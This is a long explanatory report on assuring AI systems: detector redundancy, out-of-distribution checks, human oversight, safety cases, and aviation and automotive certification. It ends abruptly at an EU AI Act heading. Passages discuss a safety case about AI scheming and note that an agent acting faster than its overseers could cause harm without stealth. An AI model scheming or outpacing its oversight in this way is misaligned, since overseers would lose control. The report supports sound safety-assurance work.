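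A guard with its own learned detector could act earlier and more smoothly, but engineers would have to assure that detector too. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using both kinds of guard in layers, as nuclear power stations do. In a nuclear station, one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third, assured to the highest standard, shuts it down. In a car, the main system might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A simple emergency brake would detect an unknown object and stop the car abruptly. A middle layer, with its own learned detector, could change lanes before the emergency brake had to act. The middle layer only has to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate, so it does not have to be reliable enough to guarantee safety. That guarantee still depends on the emergency brake and covers only the dangers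 that the brake can detect.

### Detectors that fail together

Adding a second detector seems to promise an enormous improvement. If each detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters. But detectors, like separately written programs, often fail for the same reason, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. Suppose a tenth of each detector's misses are common to both. The probability that both miss is then about

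0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001008,

or roughly 1 in 10,000. That is ten times better than one detector but a hundred times worse than the calculation that assumed independence. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared failures, so making the detectors better at everything else would hardly help.

If just 1 percent of the misses were shared, both detectors would fail together about once in 91,000 encounters. To get close to one in a million, only about a thousandth of the misses can be shared. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 3,000 misses by one detector, none of them shared, which would require about 3 million encounters. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testing can support modest confidence in independence, but not the strong confidence needed to multiply the two rates.

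Engineers can make shared failures less likely by using different sensors, training data and development teams. For example, low sun that blinds a camera does not affect radar. But some situations are hard for every detector. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim for several metres. Two separately built detectors might both lack training examples of a person underneath the car.

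A second detector also adds false alarms. If the car brakes whenever either detector reports a person, and each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 scenes, the car will brake when no one is there almost twice as often as with one detector. Requiring both to agree would remove most of the false alarms, but then a miss by either one could cause a crash.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A guard can check whether the image is unlike those the detector learned from, rather than checking the detector's answer. Researchers call this check *out-of-distribution detection*. If the image is unlike them, the guard could slow the car down before the detector makes a mistake.

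In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared dozens of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In one test, they gave a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object a mix of images of those objects and images of other things. They measured how often each method rated a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one, where guessing would score 50 percent. One of the strongest methods scored about 96 percent when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, such as photographs of fabric textures, but only about 78 percent when they were similar. The lower score matters more for a self-driving car, because it is much more likely to encounter an unusual pedestrian than something completely unlike its training images.

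Because unfamiliar scenes are rare, even a good guard would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the guard catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of ordinary scenes. In a million scenes it would raise 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so about one alarm in 54 would be correct. The car could slow slightly at each alarm, but it couldn't stop every time.

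Unfamiliar inputs are also not necessarily the dangerous ones. A detector may correctly recognize a person in a new style of coat but miss a child in an ordinary scene. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat high uncertainty as a reason to restrict what a learned controller may do, but they don't take low uncertainty as a guarantee of safety.

A guard can also look for events that contradict its predictions. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car tracking a vehicle ahead that suddenly disappears from view. Vehicles do not vanish, so something the car has failed to detect, such as a white truck against white clouds, may be blocking the view. The car can slow down or change lanes before it identifies the truck. The idea is promising because it uses knowledge about how objects behave that a single image doesn't contain, but Bloomfield and Rushby give no measurements of how well it works.

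### People as safeguards

Many companies rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. People have knowledge that the model lacks, but they tend either to ignore an automated system or to trust it too much (*automation bias*).

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. A reviewer who catches only one mistake in five provides much less protection than the phrase "a doctor checks every result" suggests.

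People working with AI can still do better than people alone. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading Versus Standard Double Reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported on a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women. An AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each X-ray, and marked suspicious areas. With the AI system, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 when two radiologists read every X-ray without AI, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower. The trial did not measure how many of the AI system's mistakes the radiologists caught.

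Supervisors also need enough time. At 40 km/h, a car travels about 55 metres in the five seconds an inattentive driver takes to regain control. In military intelligence, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, AI systems can identify 100 potential targets a day, whereas people identified 50 a year. Commanders must still approve each target, but it is difficult to review so many carefully.

Even with time and good instruments, people can persist in a mistake. In 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots shut down the right engine because they knew it supplied the cabin air on earlier models, but the ventilation on this model was different. Several instruments indicated a fault in the left engine, which later failed. The plane crashed near Kegworth, and 47 people died. A human supervisor is therefore another fallible part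 of the system, and engineers need to measure how often the supervisor catches the errors that matter.

### Safe use of AI or safe AI?

These methods all try to make a system safe without first making its model trustworthy. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that this should be the general strategy, and that developers and governments should aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". Nobody understands a large network well enough to assure it directly, so Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to find each application's hazards, decide how rare each failure must be and put checks outside the model.

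Bloomfield and Rushby expect much less from protections inside the model, such as extra training to refuse harmful requests. These protections depend on the same understanding of the situation as the answers they are supposed to check, so a misunderstanding can cause both to fail. Developers also cannot rely on fixing failures as they appear. Suppose one system has 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 faults that each do so once in 100 billion. Both fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the first system's developers will have seen practically all of its faults, while the second's will have seen about 1 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby believe that language models resemble the second system. They welcome better models, but fear that companies will then be tempted to remove the external checks.

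This strategy works well when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A conventional program can check whether a timetable written by a language model puts two trains on the same track at the same time. A bank can run a loan application through a model twice, changing only the applicant's gender, and see whether the decision changes.

General-purpose agents are the hardest case for the strategy, because little outside the model can check their work. Suppose a company uses an agent to handle its correspondence. Conventional software can stop the agent from deleting files or spending more than 100 dollars, but it cannot tell whether an email misleads a customer, because that requires understanding the email, the customer's situation and the company's intentions. Only a person or another model can judge that. The person may approve whatever the agent writes, and the other model may have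 learned from much the same text and share the agent's mistakes. The safety of the whole system then depends heavily on how good the models are, a question that "safe use" was supposed to avoid.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this. They accept that checking a system built around a language model will probably require more AI, and that correct behaviour is hard even to specify for agents that do general office work. They recommend checkers that differ from the main model and can be shown to be more reliable. This is sensible, but showing that a checker is reliable requires evidence about a model, so the two approaches overlap. Engineers can put firm external limits on what an agent can do, but they need a better model for the decisions those limits leave open.

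The two also argued in October 2025 that the threats from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all tasks, were remote. They thought that current technology was a long way from real intelligence, and that humanity's power comes more from cooperation and culture than from individual intelligence. In their longer report, from June 2025, they had conceded that AGI might arrive soon. Since then, AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, sometimes working in large teams. This progress makes "remote" a poor assumption for deciding which risks to prepare for, though it doesn't prove that AGI is close.

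A small program can check a formal proof no matter how capable the system that wrote it is, so the case for external checks doesn't depend on that forecast. But better agents also lead companies to give them more work that no such program can check. For that work, a company needs evidence about the model as well as the safeguards around it.

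## How is the evidence combined into an argument, and how far can it be trusted?

The makers of the pedestrian detector may by now have test results, proofs of a few properties and an emergency brake that acts as a guard. They still have to explain why these together justify calling the car safe enough to sell. Engineers set out such an explanation in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case for safety is called a *safety case*. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire in 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire in 1988.

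### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case has five main parts:

- A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to stop".
- *Evidence* is a record that establishes a fact, such as a test result or a checked proof.
- An *argument* is the reasoning that leads from evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim.
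- *Context* fixes what the words in a claim mean and where the claim applies. For the detector, it would include the operational design domain and the version of the software.
- An *assumption* is a statement that the argument relies on without supporting it, for instance that the car's brakes work.

Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In a small example from Hawkins, the top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. The context identifies the pump, defines routine use, and defines "adequately safe" as having every hazard reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. The argument then addresses each listed hazard in turn: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. If the analysts missed a hazard, the pump could still hurt somebody even if every box in the diagram were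 correct.

### Valid and sound arguments

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, but a valid argument is sound only if the premises really are true. The makers of the detector might argue as follows:

1. If the detector misses no more than 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians the car will meet, the car is safe enough.
2. In a test with 3,000 pedestrians, the detector found them all.
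3. A detector that passes this test misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians of the kind in the test.

Therefore, the car is safe enough.

Premise 3 is the rule of three, which gives 95 percent confidence and not certainty. But even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Premises 2 and 3 are about the people in the test, while premise 1 is about the people the car will meet. The argument needs a fourth premise, which its authors left out:

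4. The test data represent the streets where the car will drive.

Adding this premise makes the argument valid, but not necessarily sound, because the premise may be false. Suppose 2 percent of the city's pedestrians are pushing a bicycle, the test included none of them, and the detector misses half of them. The detector then misses at least 1 percent of all pedestrians, ten times the limit, despite its perfect score. Once premise 4 is written down, a reviewer can check it. The makers can compare the test images with a random sample of what cars record in that city.

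Premise 1, that the requirement is the right one, also needs support. Bloomfield and Rushby note that, before the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the safety analysis had not dealt with the danger from a single faulty sensor.

### Building a case in six stages

Researchers at the University of York have developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. It divides the work into six stages, each with a template for its part of the argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a stop-sign detector. The same stages apply to the pedestrian detector.

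In the first stage, scoping, engineers decide which of the car's safety requirements the detector has to meet, whatever technology it uses. If the car drives at up to 50 km/h, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs about 26 metres to stop from top speed. The detector might therefore have to find anyone in the car's path from 30 metres away. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues require a correct detection in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres, false detections in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and a position within 1.2 metres of the true one.

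**Stage 2: machine-learning requirements.** Developers translate these requirements into quantities they can measure on a network, and justify the translation. This is easy to get wrong. Paterson and colleagues require a *mean average precision*, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes, of at least 0.90. But a detector that finds 90 percent of signs with perfect boxes, raises no false alarms and never finds the other 10 percent would score 0.90, passing this test while failing the original requirement of 95 percent. The method calls for evidence that the threshold is good enough, and Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise measures as an open question. For pedestrians, separate limits on misses and false alarms would be safer. The detector must also meet its limits across the expected range of rain, fog, glare and obstruction.

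**Stage 3: data.** The images must be relevant to the place of use, cover the listed conditions, have accurate labels and include enough examples of each class. The stop-sign example shows how premise 4 can fail. The car is meant for British roads, but the images come from Germany. Paterson and colleagues propose removing the signs that don't exist in Britain. The remaining images would still show German roads, where cars drive and most signs stand on the opposite side from Britain.

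In stage 4, developers train many candidate networks, test them on data reserved for this purpose and choose one. Some candidates will miss fewer pedestrians but cause more unnecessary braking, so the developers have to record why they chose one balance over another.

In stage 5, verification, a separate team tests the chosen network on images the developers have never used. It looks for hard cases, such as a half-hidden person in fog at dusk. These cases help find weaknesses, but they don't show how often the network misses people on ordinary streets, so the makers need a second, representative sample to support premise 2.

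**Stage 6 is deployment.** The car's computer may store the network's weights with fewer digits than the computer that trained it, which can change the results. Engineers repeat the tests on the car's hardware and plan how to monitor the detector in use.

Engineers often have to return to earlier stages. In a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, clinical use revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis: the system could detect a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had to reconsider the hazard analysis behind stage 1. For a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the first two stages were difficult because doctors, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment.

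The developers of SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, also used AMLAS. These projects show that engineers can apply the method, but not that it makes systems safer. AMLAS is intended mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples, not for language models.

### Searching for reasons to doubt

Most safety arguments are inductive, as Hawkins explains, which means that the evidence makes the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) takes a stricter approach. It calls for deductive steps wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. People writing a safety argument must then state premises such as number 4, so the remaining doubt is about a premise that somebody can investigate rather than about the reasoning.

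Authors must also search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a step or a piece of evidence. Hawkins distinguishes two kinds. A *rebutting* challenge is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as a video of the detector missing a child. An *undercutting* challenge is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the test images come from the same streets as the training images, the detector may still be good, but the test is weak evidence that it is.

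The makers can respond by improving the car, collecting more evidence, narrowing the claim or showing that the objection is mistaken. They can also openly accept a small remaining doubt as a risk. If the doubt is significant and they can't reduce it, the case fails.

The goal is an *indefeasible* case, one that no credible new information would overturn. Alice's belief about the time fails this test because she would lose her only reason for it if she learned that the clock had stopped. A case that relies on a neural network alone will usually fail too, since someone can nearly always find another image that the network gets wrong. A case that relies on a simple guard is more likely to pass.

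The standard leaves room for judgement about which new information is credible. It also depends on how hard the team making the argument looks for such information, and a team that wants to sell a car has little reason to look hard. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore proposes a written record of each defeater's severity, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for including or dismissing it. Reviewers can then check the dismissals, where problems are easiest to hide.

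### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator may want to know how likely the top claim is to be true. One approach is to give each premise a probability and combine the probabilities. Suppose an argument needs ten premises, and an assessor is 95 percent sure of each. If the premises are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. If they are either all true or all false, it is 95 percent. If at most one can be false, it is 50 percent. The assessor's ten judgements are the same in all three calculations, and usually nobody knows which calculation is right.

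*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes another method, *Baconian probability*, which records how many of a case's known defeaters have been resolved. A case with three out of four resolved scores 3|4. Despite its name, this score is not a probability, and the method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. The score is also easy to manipulate. A case's authors could raise it from 3|4 to 19|20 by adding and answering 16 trivial objections, while leaving the one serious objection unresolved. *Defeater Cards* mentions such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and notes that people can manipulate numerical measures to create an illusion of rigour.

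*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. The support offered for a technique is usually one example with a plausible answer, rather than an experiment or a test against past cases.

Assurance 2.0 uses numbers more cautiously. Authors first make the argument logically sound, and only then estimate how strongly the evidence supports it. They consider defeaters and remaining doubts separately. However, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that practitioners must set their own thresholds for a particular system. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the result in many situations will be a verdict such as "adequate" rather than a number.

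Numbers can help engineers compare premises and find the weakest. They are much less useful for deciding whether to approve a system, because a precise-looking figure such as 97 percent may depend on a guess about whether the premises are independent.

### Cases for general-purpose models

Safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants start from a precise design. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains why this is difficult for general-purpose models. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. They often have no agreed right answers to test against, so they argue that the model is no worse than the existing system. That argument is weak if nobody ever showed that the existing system was safe. A supplier may also change a model without telling the companies that rent it.

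Developers of the most capable models have often used *inability arguments*, which claim that a model can't cause a certain harm even if it tries. Google DeepMind wrote one about *scheming*, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding this from the people overseeing it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that DeepMind had identified important defeaters itself, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The outside reviewers replied that nobody can accept the remaining risk while defeaters are unmitigated. The case also had no analysis of which claims mattered most or how much confidence each needed.

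The example of RobotCorp, the firm that uses Gemini 2.5 to write code, builds on DeepMind's case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* adds claims about oversight and other safeguards, so that the case no longer depends mainly on inability. This is an improvement because an inability argument can fail for the next model. But serious defeaters remain. One claim in the case is that agents under oversight can't cause harm unless they are as stealthy as the best humans, but an agent that acted faster than its overseers could respond wouldn't need stealth. The top claim's target of 1 in 10,000 also has no derivation.

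*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a case about the misuse of AI for hacking, which includes the claim that monitoring "detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day". The word "all" makes this claim impossible to support, because a company can measure how quickly it detected the attacks it knows about but can't use those records to show that there were no others.

### A driving system that follows spoken requests

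Some newer driving systems steer the car with a single *vision-language-action* model, which takes in camera images and written or spoken instructions. These models build on vision-language models, which combine images and text. Accepting instructions creates a new hazard, because a passenger can ask for something dangerous, such as reversing when someone is behind the car.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for one such system, SimLingo. It examines what could go wrong in nine situations, including junctions, overtaking and reversing. It also gives two reusable patterns of argument, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. Both are necessary because a car that refused every instruction would be useless and might ignore a sensible request to stop.

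The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Its context is CARLA, a driving simulator in which, according to the case, vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. A passenger learns very little from this claim if it covers only the simulator. To cover real streets, the argument needs the premise that CARLA represents them, which is the weakest part of the case. Real pedestrians step back when a car fails to slow down, follow each other across the road and run after balls, so their movement is not random. One of the requirements also reflects the simulator, since the researchers say that SimLingo must accept safe instructions to avoid collecting too many penalty points.

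The researchers present this as early work and plan to cover ambiguous and malicious instructions later. Their patterns are useful for organising the problem. To apply the case to a real car, its makers would need to compare the simulator with recorded traffic and test the system on a track.

### The Nimrod

The best-known criticism of safety cases followed the loss of an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and his paper *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) describes how. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the case to the aircraft's manufacturers, who charged several hundred thousand pounds. None of the people who flew or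 maintained the Nimrods at their base took part. Officials signed the case off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40 percent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or had no proper remedy.

The review, which Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes, blames a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. The belief also relied on an unstated assumption, much like the detector's, that the future would resemble the past, but the aircraft were ageing, maintenance was getting harder and the RAF was using them more heavily.

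Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. The review recommended that they be shorter and written in-house with operators' help. It also recommended renaming them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. According to the military aviation regulator, the UK MAA (2014), the government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations but rejected the new name.

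### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is more basic than bad practice. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses "safety case" only for an argument that a system is safe. People who set out to write such an argument will look for supporting evidence and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson adds that someone can always argue that a system is safe, even when it isn't.

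The SimLingo method illustrates the risk. It begins with a search for hazards, but its procedure for adding evidence is to search the system's documents for support for each claim. Its listed steps don't include a search for evidence against the claim.

Leveson prefers to start from the harm and look for ways it could happen. When analysts did this for an American missile defence system, they found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended. This is strong evidence for this kind of analysis, but not against safety cases, because engineers can use its results as the list of hazards in a case. Leveson also overstates the Nimrod investigation's findings when she says it placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave listed seven contributing factors and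 concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

In another reply, on a mailing list, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, the engineers who check civil aircraft for the American regulator don't suffer from it badly. The question is fair, but those engineers work with detailed objectives that specify what evidence manufacturers should provide. Someone writing a safety case has more freedom to choose flattering evidence. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that writing a case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

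Hawkins acknowledges the danger and proposes changing how engineers write cases. After each step, they look for challenges before continuing, and they change the design if a challenge succeeds. Independent reviewers then examine the result. This should help, especially if the reviewers gain nothing from approval, but Hawkins only illustrates the method with the insulin pump and does not measure whether it reduces bias.

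### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found very little serious research on whether the effort spent on them would do more good elsewhere. The main study of their effectiveness relied on earlier literature and interviews, and reports of successful projects are little more than detailed anecdotes. Two of the three researchers helped to create AMLAS, so they had good reason to present the evidence more favourably than they did.

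Better evidence is hard to get. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no manager will pay two teams to build the same railway signalling system, one with a case and one without. Serious accidents are also too rare for a simple comparison. Habli and colleagues note that most other safety methods have the same problem, so they want to compare safety cases with alternatives such as detailed prescriptive standards. They reject the objection that engineers write cases only after finishing a system, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously.

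Until such comparisons exist, the best reason to require a case is that it lets outsiders check its premises. The reviewers of DeepMind's case could identify its weaknesses because the company had written its argument down. But how far an approved case can be trusted depends on how well its reviewers looked for flaws.

### Language models as reviewers

The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and reviewers have limited time. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could help review such cases. The researchers turned established review criteria into formal rules, used these to write instructions for four models, and had them review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 produced the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash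 did less well. The models found some real problems but sometimes made things up or wrote comments too general to be useful. The researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

All four models are now far behind the best, so these results probably understate what current models can do. The study scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but those scores do not measure how often a model would miss a fatal flaw. Researchers could measure that by planting known flaws in good cases and counting how many the models find. Even an excellent reviewer cannot check everything from the document alone. It may notice that the argument for the detector depends on representative test data, but somebody has to compare those data with the streets.

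Using AI to write safety cases carries a different risk. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their own system better. If a language model writes the case and the engineers only approve it, they may lose that benefit even if the document is better.

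## What do regulators and certifiers require today?

A company that buys the pedestrian detector will probably never read its safety case, only a certificate or the maker's signed declaration. What the buyer can conclude from either document depends on whether somebody examined the detector, the way it was built, or the maker's organisation.

### Product, process and organisation

A *product certificate* is a statement that a particular design met stated requirements. If a car's detector has one, the buyer can infer that the detector met those requirements, as long as the car runs the certified version and drives in the conditions the certificate covers.

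A *process certificate* covers how the developers worked, such as whether they wrote requirements for their images, kept the test images separate and recorded each training run. To conclude anything about the detector itself, the buyer must also assume that developers who work this way usually produce safe detectors. Decades of safe flying support that assumption for conventional aircraft software, but learned systems have no comparable record.

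An *organisational certificate* shows that a company has policies for AI, people responsible for them and a procedure for handling complaints. This is useful to know about a supplier, since somebody will have to fix the detector when it fails. But the certificate covers only the company's management, so a certified company can still sell a detector that misses every wheelchair user at night.

Most regimes mix these objects, and several are unfinished:

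| Sector | Object certified | Evidence required | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, Europe | Aircraft or equipment, largely through its development process | Data records, independent tests, limits of use, a workable human role | Rules proposed; regulator handles early projects case by case |
| Aviation, United States | Aircraft or equipment | Agreed separately for each project | Evidence agreed for one low-risk advisory function |
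| Automated driving, UN rules | Vehicle type and the maker's safety management | Safety case, audit, track and road tests | Motorway lane-keeping in force; general regulation not in force |
| Automated driving, voluntary standards | Safety case or development process | Safety argument, data requirements, hazard analysis | Published |
| High-risk AI in the EU | System and the provider's quality management | Technical documentation, risk management, data checks | Main duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
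| AI management, any sector | Organisation | Policies, responsibilities, internal audits | Certificates available |
| Large AI developers, Illinois | Developer | Annual independent audit | Starts in 2028 |

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules before it approves many products, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is learning from individual projects and will generalise later. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the two approaches from the point of view of the manufacturers they work for, which want to avoid certifying the same product twice.

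EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The AI Act requires the EU to reflect the Act's duties for high-risk AI in aviation law, and the proposal turns those duties into detailed specifications. The specifications cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March 2026 and EASA still had to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

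Until the rules are final, applicants work from EASA's concept papers and from special conditions for each project. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent.

The core of EASA's approach is *learning assurance*. This means the planned steps that justify confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained part performs well enough on new inputs. Engineers usually draw development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. A learned part adds a second V, so the whole diagram looks like a W. PilotEye, a camera system that warns pilots of birds, gliders and parachutes, was going through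 certification with both agencies in October 2025, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. For a system of that kind, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Engineers use the aircraft's safety assessment to decide what the network must detect, in which conditions and how reliably.
2. They collect and label images, check them against written requirements for accuracy and coverage, and separate the training images from the test images.
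3. They train candidate networks, record exactly how they produced each one, and choose one.
4. They test it on independent images, including unusual and disturbed ones, and estimate how well it will do on images it has never seen.
5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded it.
6. They test the complete system against the original requirements.

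Estimating performance on new images is the hardest of these. EASA wants a numerical bound, and a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality provides one. With n independent test images, there is at most a 5 percent chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than

√(ln 20 / 2n).

For 10,000 images, this margin is 1.2 percentage points. Shrinking it to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million images. Like the rule of three, the bound holds only if the test images represent what the camera will record in flight.

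To limit the damage failures could cause, EASA will at first consider only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and only at software levels C and D, where a failure would have major or minor effects. An applicant cannot get a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system. A car's pedestrian detector would not yet be eligible under these rules, because missing a pedestrian can mean a death, which the aviation scale would class as at least hazardous.

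The planned joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, has the same restriction. A committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, is writing it, and both regulators are taking part. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027.

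The FAA has the more basic concern that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network instead of evaluating the network that flies. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the trained network and show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include the expected error, how much a small change in the input changes the output, how completely the data cover the valid inputs, and what the network does outside its operational design domain.

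The FAA has a good case for the levels that regulators currently allow, because direct evidence is practical to collect. By the rule of three, 3,000 representative hours without a failure support the limit for minor failures, and 300,000 support the limit for major failures. A hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day would log the 300,000 hours in 300 days. At higher levels, testing takes too long, and regulators would have to rely mainly on the development process, which has no track record for learned systems. This is probably one reason the committee cannot agree on levels A and B.

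The FAA's own pilot project was deliberately low-risk. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations. The agreement did not approve a product, but later applicants can use it as an example.

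Aviation comes closest to covering all three parts of soundness. The safety assessment supplies the requirements, the operational design domain defines the intended uses, and an authority reviews the evidence before flight. EASA (2026) also expects evidence that people can perform their role in abnormal conditions, because putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. So far, though, this approach covers only systems whose failure would do limited harm, and the rules are not final.

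### Road vehicles

In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority has to approve an automated car before it goes on sale. Europe, Japan and many countries elsewhere use *type approval*, in which an authority examines a design before it goes on sale. Under either system, makers can use two voluntary documents to organise their evidence.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends to AI the car safety standards on faults and on the safety of the intended function. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the learned part, set requirements for its data, analyse the causes of its errors and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less consensus than a full standard, so ISO can publish it sooner.

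UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole automated vehicle. It requires a safety case and gives a long list of subjects the case must address. Such lists help teams find hazards they had not thought of, because they include what other engineers learned from hard experience. An independent assessor checks the case against the standard. But UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular road test. The maker chooses the safety target, so how demanding the assessment is depends on that choice.

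The UN has had a binding rule for one narrow kind of automated driving since 2021. Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's constant attention, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Limiting the operational design domain to these roads avoids most of the problem of driving safely around pedestrians.

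A general regulation on automated driving would remove that restriction. The UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026, and a vote in its parent body is planned for June. Under the UN agreement, governments then have six months to object before a new regulation takes effect, so this one could not take effect before about the end of 2026.

The draft combines all three objects of certification. Authorities would audit the maker's safety management, examine the safety case and test the car on a track and on public roads. The car would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This requirement is sensible for the people around the car and stricter than beating the average driver, but it is also harder to verify. Police records provide a crash rate for all drivers, but nobody has recorded a separate rate for competent and careful ones.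 An authority could approve a car whose maker had completed every procedural step and still not know whether the car meets the standard.

### The EU AI Act

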